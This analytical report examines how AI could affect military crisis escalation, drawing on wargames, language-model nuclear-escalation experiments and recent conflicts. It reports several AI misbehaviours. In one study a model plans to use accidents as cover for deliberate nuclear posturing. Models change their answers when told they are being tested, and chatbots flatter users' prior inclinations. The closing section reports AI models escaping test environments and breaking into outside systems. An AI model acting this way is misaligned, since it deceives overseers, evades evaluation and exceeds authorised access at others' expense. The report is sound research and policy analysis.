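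Each team advised the American president during a confrontation between a US carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first round, the team recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the weapon was very accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second round, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. The researchers also randomly varied whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

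China's behaviour had a significant effect on what the teams chose, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. The teams' responsiveness to what their rival did after the accident is encouraging, because it gives a government some chance of calming the situation. It is less encouraging that they recommended much the same rules for an accurate weapon as for an inaccurate one.

The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the teams were split evenly, each comparison would be between two groups of 24, with only about a 50% chance of detecting a rise from half the teams to three quarters. The teams also had time to talk and faced no automated opponent firing back, so the game tested how experts handle an accident but not whether they could respond fast enough.

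Keating played a similar game at Hoover in the autumn of 2025. His group played senior Chinese military leaders, whose naval commander wanted to switch on an AI hub that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The hub had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. The group agreed but kept a human in the loop, so the hub was not supposed to fire without a person's approval. A few days later in the scenario, it malfunctioned and killed American troops anyway.

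Every group that played kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. That counts against the claim that pressure will quickly drive people to hand over control. But the malfunction was scripted, so the game gives no evidence of how likely one would be.

An earlier series of games that Schneider helped to run is more worrying. In it, 580 players faced a fictional crisis between two nuclear powers. Some teams learned that their rival might be able to disable their nuclear command system with a cyberattack. Many of these teams decided to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or even to automate the launch. They seem to have feared being unable to retaliate more than losing control to a machine.

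Schneider also worked with CNAS on a game set around 2030, in which the United States and China both sent large uncrewed forces into a crisis over the Philippines. Breaking Defense (2024) notes that remote control sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link works. So even if people control every vessel, they may misjudge what is happening around it.

### What the war with Iran can show

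The United States used both Maven and Claude, Anthropic's language model, widely in its 2026 bombing campaign against Iran, according to officials cited by Keating. A targeting mistake killed at least 175 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab. As of June 2026, it was not clear whether either system had played a part in that strike.

The war shows that a major power will rely on AI-assisted targeting in an intensive campaign. It is much harder to say how many of the strikes or mistakes would have happened without AI. A flash war needs two sides that can respond to each other at similar speed. This war provides little evidence about flash wars, since the United States had an overwhelming advantage and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

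The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is closer to the case people fear. Keating describes it as probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both used AI-augmented weapons. It ended in a ceasefire, which shows that fighting can remain controllable when such weapons are used, though one short conflict cannot establish that they are safe.

Some coverage compared the Minab strike with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which also resulted from a targeting error. That bombing caused a diplomatic crisis but no military exchange. China was much weaker then and on better terms with the United States. It also had no automated system ready to respond, so its leaders could take several days to decide what to do.

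### Time to decide about nuclear weapons

Few analysts expect a government to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) calls this unlikely, now or in the future, but lists machine speed among the ways AI could make people more likely to choose war.

According to Horowitz, a government may fear losing a conventional war so fast that it has no time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, or pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to fire. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Keating that a rapid American victory in a war over Taiwan, made possible by better use of AI, could pressure China to use nuclear weapons right away.

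Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. Nuclear war plans already account for conventional defeat, often under great time pressure. Losing a fleet quickly does not destroy a state's missile submarines. The danger is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share command networks, because a fast conventional campaign could then damage a state's ability to retaliate.

Faster detection could give leaders substantially more time to decide. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 10 minutes to detect and assess it, and an order to retaliate takes 5 minutes to reach the forces. Leaders then have 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts detection and assessment to 4 minutes, they have 21. Horowitz thinks the extra time could help them reason carefully instead of relying on the quick, intuitive judgement people tend to use under pressure.

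A rival's use of AI could take that time away again. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute described to Keating a scenario in which the United States attacks a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. If the launch failed, battle-management software might choose a submarine near the Chinese coast as the best replacement. That would be a sensible choice for hitting the target, but it would give China far less time to work out whether the attack was nuclear.

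If the submarine's missile took 12 minutes to arrive, Chinese leaders would have 3 minutes to decide with the faster warning system. They would have none with the slower system, because assessment and transmission would take 15 minutes. Faster analysis helps them in both cases, but here it does not make up for the shorter flight.

A state with a secure second strike can still speed up its sensors without speeding up its replies.

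## Advice from language models in a crisis

In a crisis, staff officers might ask a language model to summarise reports of a rival's troop movements, draft a list of responses or play the rival in a wargame. If the summary is wrong or the list is lopsided, leaders may miscalculate even if they make every decision themselves.

### Military uses

Most of the public evidence on military use of language models is American. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists eight US programmes and contracts from May 2024 to July 2025. Defense Llama, which the company Scale AI adapted from a Meta model, suggests courses of action and analyses adversaries. In November 2024, Anthropic's Claude became available on a classified network, where it could summarise intelligence. Thunderforge, which began in March 2025, uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in automated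 wargames, at first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. By July 2025 the Pentagon had also hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop software agents for work that included planning and targeting.

Contracts show how the Pentagon hopes to use language models, and its officers' actual use can lag well behind. But American forces did use Claude widely in the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to the officials Keating cited. Britain has tried language models in training simulations and intelligence analysis. Much less is public about China's use, apart from research such as the DeepSeek simulations at Xi'an.

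In nearly all of these uses, the model advises and a person decides. Most of the experiments instead let the model decide, because decisions are easier to score than advice.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one model in charge of eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages to the others and choose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. Another model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and with three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention that the events were simulated.

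All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began in peace. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases a nation launched nuclear weapons. The experiment had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been more careful.

Lamparth and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 48 teams of experts by giving them all the same Taiwan Strait crisis. Each model wrote out the discussion of an imaginary team of six and then picked the team's actions, and did this 80 times.

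Later papers have overstated the result. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, but the original abstract says only that their responses can be more aggressive. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. However, 48 teams are too few to reveal small differences. In the first round, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon.

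Teams of experts that had chosen de-escalatory actions in the first round still chose aggressive ones in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models.

In the imaginary discussions, the players made short statements and rarely disagreed. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change the team's choices. A planner who asked one of these models to play a reckless enemy general would have got much the same choices by asking it to play a cautious one.

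The models responded to orders, though not always sensibly. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included these priorities.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and a much longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had the bigger army.

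Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had chosen. Payne measured bluffing by the gap between announcements and actions.

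He also built in accidents, so that any move at the nuclear level, even a warning, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, which begins with a strike on a military target. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening to destroy cities. The first figure may be slightly too high. Payne's scale ranks a threat against cities above a tactical strike, so a model that only made the threat was also counted as having reached tactical use. He records three such threats before any nuclear use. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated a lesser choice.

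The game's rules help explain these numbers. In each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Both sides lost troops and weapons in a nuclear exchange, but the score did not account for the people it killed. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, but under these rules conceding made a loss more likely.

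Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The models also had nobody to answer to afterwards. But human players in a wargame are not in danger either. No human teams played the same game, so we can't tell how much of the nuclear use came from the models and how much from the rules.

Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and after 4 of the 28 moves (14 per cent) at or above the level of tactical nuclear use.

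#### Deadlines

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost every game against another model without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of all its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Claude won every game against another model without a deadline and a third of those with one.

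GPT-5.2's earlier restraint misled its rivals. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude had good evidence of GPT-5.2's past behavior, but that behavior was a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 would do when facing defeat.

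Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one scenario, the models read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. These are close to instructions to escalate. But GPT-5.2 also reached the level of tactical use in a contest over mineral deposits, where its country's survival was not at stake. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won everything, so a losing side had no reason to wait.

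In a real crisis, officials often include deadlines in the questions they ask. A language model may give more aggressive advice when asked "What can we do before the ultimatum expires on Friday?" than when asked the same question without the date.

#### Accidents

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in total. The game prompted models to consider telling the other side that an escalation had been unintended, but none ever did. Some planned to exploit the accidents. Claude, for example, reasoned that an accident its rival did not know about could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing.

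The rival models treated each other's accidents as deliberate. After an accident by Claude, GPT-5.2 wrote of its opponent's "consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain what others do by their character instead of their circumstances.

Assuming that Claude's surprises were deliberate may not have been much of an error. In the middle of the scale, from nuclear demonstrations to the first tactical strikes, Claude's actions were more severe than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. If accidents caused 10 of those 70 percentage points, a rival that assumed every surprise was deliberate would have been right six times out of seven. GPT-5.2 went beyond its announcements in only about 10 per cent of all its turns, so an accident was a much more plausible explanation when it did. A state that constantly bluffs will struggle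 to convince others that an escalation was accidental, whether or not a machine is advising it.

### How much depends on the test

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has worked with Scale AI on a simpler method, giving many models the same multiple-choice questions. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put 400 scenarios to seven models. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less escalation when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain.

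Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, for a second benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They varied the country and the wording, asked eight models each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

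*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models the last move of a game against a rival with no nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike won the game immediately, with no risk of retaliation, and the instructions did not mention civilians.

GPT-5.2 took part in Payne's, Touchent's and the nuclear benchmark's tests, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

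| Test | What GPT-5.2 faced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, nuclear benchmark | One question, five possible answers, no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns, with territory to win | Level of tactical use in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns, with territory to win | Level of tactical use in 100% of games |
| Touchent | One last move, unarmed rival, launching wins | Launch in 93% to 100% of runs |

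Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in about 20 per cent of 11-turn games. GPT-5.2 used them in about that share of games without a deadline (though those games were longer), but in a far higher share of games with one. The rest of the difference must come from the situation, the incentives and the wording.

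Language models appeared milder in a test that offered them milder options. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) had six models repeat four simulations that American universities had run with students, on subjects such as Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models justified their choices mostly by appealing to stability and cooperation. They picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

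A change of language can also alter a model's choices within a single test. In the version of Touchent's game where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning easily, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also instructed it to reason only in English, the launch rate rose to 93 per cent; when the instruction was to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so switching languages would not reliably prevent a launch. But American and Japanese staff officers could ask the same model the same question about a shared crisis and get different advice.

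Language models can give different answers when asked the same question again. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others.

The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this a bias, because states have different doctrines. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adjusting advice to the country is an improvement on the models of 2024, which played pacifists and sociopaths the same way. It could still mislead a planner if the model has learned a stereotype of a country instead of its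 policy.

### Making models less escalatory

Wording can also make a model less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to escalate readily. They changed settings that any officer could change.

Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Having the model write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Prompting the model to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent, and adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by 8 per cent.

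Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They showed that at least one model can easily be made less aggressive. But they ran each version only ten times, and even the less aggressive versions escalated over the 14 days. They also had no way to measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A model that advised giving in to every demand would have received an excellent score, though its advice might encourage a rival to demand more.

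Lowering the temperature also makes a model repeat its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good. An officer who sees the same recommendation ten times in a row may trust it more than if the recommendations had varied.

Prompts can also make a model more likely to escalate, perhaps without the writer intending it. In the nuclear benchmark, three of the eight models made nuclear choices significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when the prompt included sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Officials are most likely to write such sentences when they are frightened.

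### When a model may recognise a test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) gives good reason to doubt that. It reports on 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which rated from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war.

The scenarios combined high or low values of five factors: the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. That made 32 combinations, and each model judged every one ten times. It then did so again with one extra sentence at the start: "You are tested for alignment with human values." (Alignment here means acting as people want.)

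The sentence cut the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3 and lowered it in all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This change occurred mainly because the models gave less weight to winning and to support at home. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

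An armed force that gave a model an obvious safety test could therefore end up with a more warlike adviser than it expected. The experiment does not show that the models were deceptive, because a sentence about human values might change the answers simply by making those values more prominent in the prompt. It also cannot show how often models recognise a test without being told.

Recognising a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. Launching a missile in a board game harms nobody, so a model that takes the game at face value might launch more readily than it would recommend in a real crisis. Payne's use of states called Alpha and Beta may have had a similar effect. Researchers therefore cannot correct for test awareness just by assuming that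 every model is more dangerous than it looks.

### Shaping a leader's options

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise rules out the role that GPT-5.2 and Claude played in Payne's games, but it still allows a model to write the intelligence summary or the list of options. Jensen and colleagues think that is where language models might influence a nuclear decision.

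A language model is more likely to produce an extreme option when staff use it to collect ideas than when they ask it for a single decision. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five answers to a particular question. A single answer would usually recommend something else, but a staff officer who runs the question five times has about a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one recommendation of a nuclear threat, which may then go on the president's list of options. The president can reject it, and a good staff would prepare for extreme options anyway. The danger is that leaders come to see nuclear threats as a normal part of any list.

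Rivera and colleagues raise the possibility that language models meant only to advise could in practice make the decisions, if busy officials approve whatever the models propose. Automation bias makes that plausible. Language models may add another problem because they tend to agree with the person asking.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured this tendency in an experiment in which 1,500 people worked through ten decision problems each and had a total of 10,000 interactions with a chatbot. The paper reports that the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination. Suppose a leader is deciding whether to blockade an island, and there are five good arguments on each side. If the chatbot raises 60 per cent of the arguments that support his first inclination and 31 per cent of the others, he hears about twice as many arguments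 for what he already wanted to do as against it. He could end up as overconfident as country A in Fearon's example.

But people do not always act on advice that impresses them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet donations did not differ across the three conditions. A president deciding about a blockade has more at stake than a donor, and has generals, diplomats and intelligence officers who can object.

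Some of the model faults seen in these experiments could be useful to those advisers. If five runs of the same question produce three different recommendations, a leader who sees all five can tell that the case is less clear than any one answer made it seem. Staff can also describe the crisis from the rival's point of view, or tell the model that the leader prefers the opposite course, and see which arguments the model still makes. Lamparth and colleagues point out that models could run far more wargames than people can, which would let states look for ways to avoid inadvertent escalation before a crisis begins. Planners would have to use several models, or they might mistake one model's tendencies for their enemy's.

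## Unclear signals and acts of unknown origin

In a crisis, leaders and their advisers, whether generals or language models, have to judge a rival's intentions from what they see it do. They can learn something from a warship off the coast only if sending it involved significant expense or risk, its purpose is clear, and they know who sent it. AI can weaken each of these conditions.

### What makes a signal credible

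Fearon's account of bluffing explains why states discount each other's statements. He later distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it takes an expensive step in advance, such as moving a fleet. It ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it if it later backs down, as a leader does by making a public threat that would be humiliating to abandon.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that its rival would fight over an island. A determined rival would send a crewed warship 90 per cent of the time, but a bluffing one would do so only 10 per cent of the time, because it does not want to risk its sailors over an island it will not fight for. If a warship appears, the government should raise its estimate to 75 per cent.

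| What appears off the island | Chance of seeing it if the rival is determined | Chance if the rival is bluffing | Revised chance that the rival is determined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crewed warship | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| A cheap uncrewed vessel | 90% | 60% | 33% |
| A costly autonomous vessel that may come without orders | 93% | 37% | 46% |

A bluffing rival is much more willing to send the cheap vessel, so the government learns little from its arrival. A rival would be as reluctant to risk the costly autonomous vessel as the warship, but the autonomous vessel has a 30 per cent chance of turning up even if nobody sent it. A government unaware of this fault would put the chance that the rival is determined at 75 per cent, when it should be 46 per cent. The same calculation applies if a third party might have sent the vessel, because a third party's act is no evidence of the rival's resolve.

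### Drones and uncrewed ships

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. That December, a rocket attack that Washington blamed on an Iranian-backed militia killed one American contractor in Iraq. The United States bombed the militia and, a week after the rocket attack, killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

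Protesters had also attacked the American embassy in Baghdad by then, so the contractor's death does not fully explain the difference. But players in RAND's wargame made a similar distinction, tolerating the loss of machines until someone sank a crewed submarine. When a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the United States protested and continued its flights.

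Governments seem to be under less pressure to avenge a drone than a pilot. That makes each clash less dangerous but clashes more likely, because both sending a drone and shooting one down are less risky. If shooting down a crewed aircraft has a 5 per cent chance of starting a wider fight and shooting down a drone has a 1 per cent chance, shooting down ten drones carries about twice the risk of shooting down one crewed aircraft.

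Uncrewed forces can still show resolve. A state that keeps sending expensive drones after losing several is visibly accepting losses, even if no one dies. The signal is weakest when a state sends a single cheap drone only once. Destroying a drone also lets a government object forcefully without killing anyone.

It can also be hard to know whether anyone ordered a drone to fly where it did. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Moscow said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, insisted it was not. NATO held consultations and sent more aircraft to the region but did not attack Russia.

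This ambiguity arose with fairly simple drones. With autonomous navigation, the software might also have chosen the route. A navy can radio a captain who strays and ask why, but it may have to recover and study an autonomous vessel's records to learn why the vessel strayed.

Its explanation may not convince anybody either. "Our software failed" costs nothing to say, and a state that had sent the vessel deliberately would say the same thing. A channel between Washington and Beijing for reporting AI incidents would deliver the message faster without making it more believable. Grounding every vessel of the same type might help, because a state that was using them to probe its rival would not want to do that. (In Payne's simulated crises, none of the models even tried to explain an accident.)

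### Threats that a machine would carry out

Automation can also make a signal stronger. A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

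*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this reasoning to nuclear launch systems. A computer won't take into account that a launch would be irrational unless somebody has programmed it to. A leader who hands it the decision therefore gives up the choice to hold back, which should make the threat easier to believe.

A survey experiment gave British respondents a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin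 has given the order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acted | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% either way) |
| Support for NATO action | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

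In the first study, 20 per cent of respondents who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 11 per cent of those who read about the ordinary threat. The second study left out a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would have the final say. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the drop in support for NATO action was no longer statistically significant.

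Automation made members of Parliament (MPs) less willing to defy Russia, even though they did not think Russia any more likely to carry out its threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate because the system was unfamiliar, or may have thought voters would more readily forgive backing down to a machine. If the second explanation is right, automation gave the MPs political cover but did not make the threat more credible.

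A real leader would also have to convince his rivals that the system was on. He might announce it but secretly keep an override, and foreign intelligence agencies could hardly be as certain as they were in the scenario. The experiment is better evidence that an automated threat might work than that anyone could easily make such a threat.

It also points to a danger for the state making the threat. In Schelling's model of surprise attack, a state with a lot to gain from surprise may do better to strike first once the chance of a mistaken attack by its rival passes 10 per cent. Adding 13 points to a frightened government's estimate of the risk of a mistake could take the estimate past that level. Britain could not hope to disarm Russia, so it would have strong reasons to back down instead, but a rival with a better chance of disarming its enemy might attack.

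A third group in the experiment read a vaguer nuclear threat, which they found less credible and persuasive than either explicit threat. So spelling out a threat can make it more believable even if a person remains in control.

### Fabricated video and audio

Software can now imitate a government's spokesman well enough to deceive journalists. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is some evidence of how much such imitations matter in a war between nuclear-armed states.

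The crisis began with a dispute over who was responsible for an attack. On 22 April, attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organising the attack, while Pakistan denied this and called it a false flag operation. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British think tank BASIC, recounts how India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan on 7 May. The two countries then fired missiles and drones at each other until a ceasefire on 10 May.

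On 8 May a video appeared to show Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighters. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* traced the footage to a press conference he gave the previous December. A detection tool rated the audio as almost certainly AI-generated and the footage as mostly real. The Times of India, The Statesman, the Free Press Journal and the broadcaster News18 Bangla reported the admission as genuine and later withdrew or rewrote their reports.

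No known military decision was based on this video. Pakistan's commanders knew which aircraft they had lost, and India's could consult their own radar and pilots' reports. Ordinary viewers were the least able to check it. Pakistani journalists exposed the fake during the fighting, as The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) shows.

A fact-checker quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* said that a month's worth of misinformation had arrived within a few hours. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, examined 427 of the most worrying posts on X. X had put a warning on only 73 of them, according to the group's *Disinformation spread to mainstream channels*. Many of the falsehoods needed no AI, since an old photograph with a new caption can be enough to mislead people.

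On 15 May Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's Daily Telegraph had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". The newspaper had published no such article, and the front page he was relying on appeared to be AI-generated, according to Geo News' *Ishaq Dar cites fabricated article regarding Pakistan Air Force*. The ceasefire was five days old by then, so his mistake did not affect the fighting, but it shows that ministers and their staff may not check a flattering story.

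Alt News' *Pak deputy PM leads nation in praising Air Force* reported that India's government accused Pakistan of "intentionally" lending official weight to the fake. Dar may have believed the clipping was real. Indian officials scored a political point in May by calling his use of it deliberate, but if he had quoted a forged Indian threat, the same judgement might have been more dangerous.

That is plausible. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a false online report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The report was plain text, and the two countries were not in a crisis.

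Fakes could also make it harder for leaders to stop fighting, by convincing the public that its side is winning. But BASIC lists face-saving narratives among the things that helped end the 2025 crisis, and an imaginary victory can provide one. Both publics could accept the ceasefire because both thought they had won. The harm may come later, if leaders or voters on both sides go into the next crisis overestimating their strength, like country A in Fearon's example.

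Once people know that software can imitate a general, they may also doubt real messages. A government can dismiss an authentic recording as fake, and its rival may ignore a genuine televised offer to stop fighting. Leaders who can telephone one another depend less on recordings and broadcasts.

### Attribution and entanglement

After a cyber intrusion, even the victim's experts may not know who is responsible. Investigators trace the computers the intruder used, compare the code and working habits with those in earlier intrusions, and draw on intelligence from spies. Intruders make this harder by working through machines in other countries or copying another group's tools. Even if investigators identify the hackers, they may still not know whether a government gave the order.

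Attribution improves with time, but time may be short in a crisis. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) gives an example from February 1998. While the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that somebody had broken into its military networks. The White House official Richard Clarke recalled that the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

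Even after correctly identifying an intruder, a network's operator may not know what the intruder wanted. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, explains that most serious cyberattacks require hackers to enter a network beforehand to prepare. To the operator, this often looks the same as spying. Acton adds that proving a piece of malicious software can only spy offers little reassurance, since an intruder could still use the vulnerability it came through to attack.

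A mistake of this kind is most dangerous when it involves sensors, networks or bases that nuclear and conventional forces share, an arrangement known as entanglement. Acton (2019) says in *For Better or for Worse* that the United States increasingly relies on communications and warning systems that serve both kinds of forces, and that Russia and China probably do too. All three plan to attack such systems in a conventional war because the systems help the enemy's conventional forces fight.

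If the United States built long-range gliding missiles with conventional warheads, China's best means of detecting their launch would probably be its early-warning satellites. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would therefore have a military reason to disable those satellites. But China also needs them to detect a nuclear attack. If they failed during the war, China's leaders would have to guess whether a nuclear strike was coming or the United States only wanted to protect its conventional missiles.

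China or Russia could also provoke the United States without meaning to. In 2018 the United States declared that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. China or Russia could make such an attack while trying only to slow down American ships and aircraft.

Cyber operations can have the same effect even if nobody chooses a nuclear-related target. Malware aimed at a conventional network could spread to a nuclear one, or a state could mistake a third country's spying for an attack by its enemy. A state could even conclude that it was under attack without finding an intruder, because it believed its enemy was skilled enough to leave no trace. Acton notes that operators might blame sabotage for a breakdown caused by ageing equipment, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves.

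Software agents would probably make several of these mistakes more likely. They let more people attempt more intrusions, and an agent with a loosely worded goal might enter a network its operators never meant it to enter. If spies, criminals and companies all use the same few models, investigators will find it harder to identify them by their working habits. Attribution could still get faster, since defenders can use similar agents to search their records and analyze malware.

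### AI models that strayed out of tests

In 2026, AI systems broke into networks that nobody had told them to attack. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

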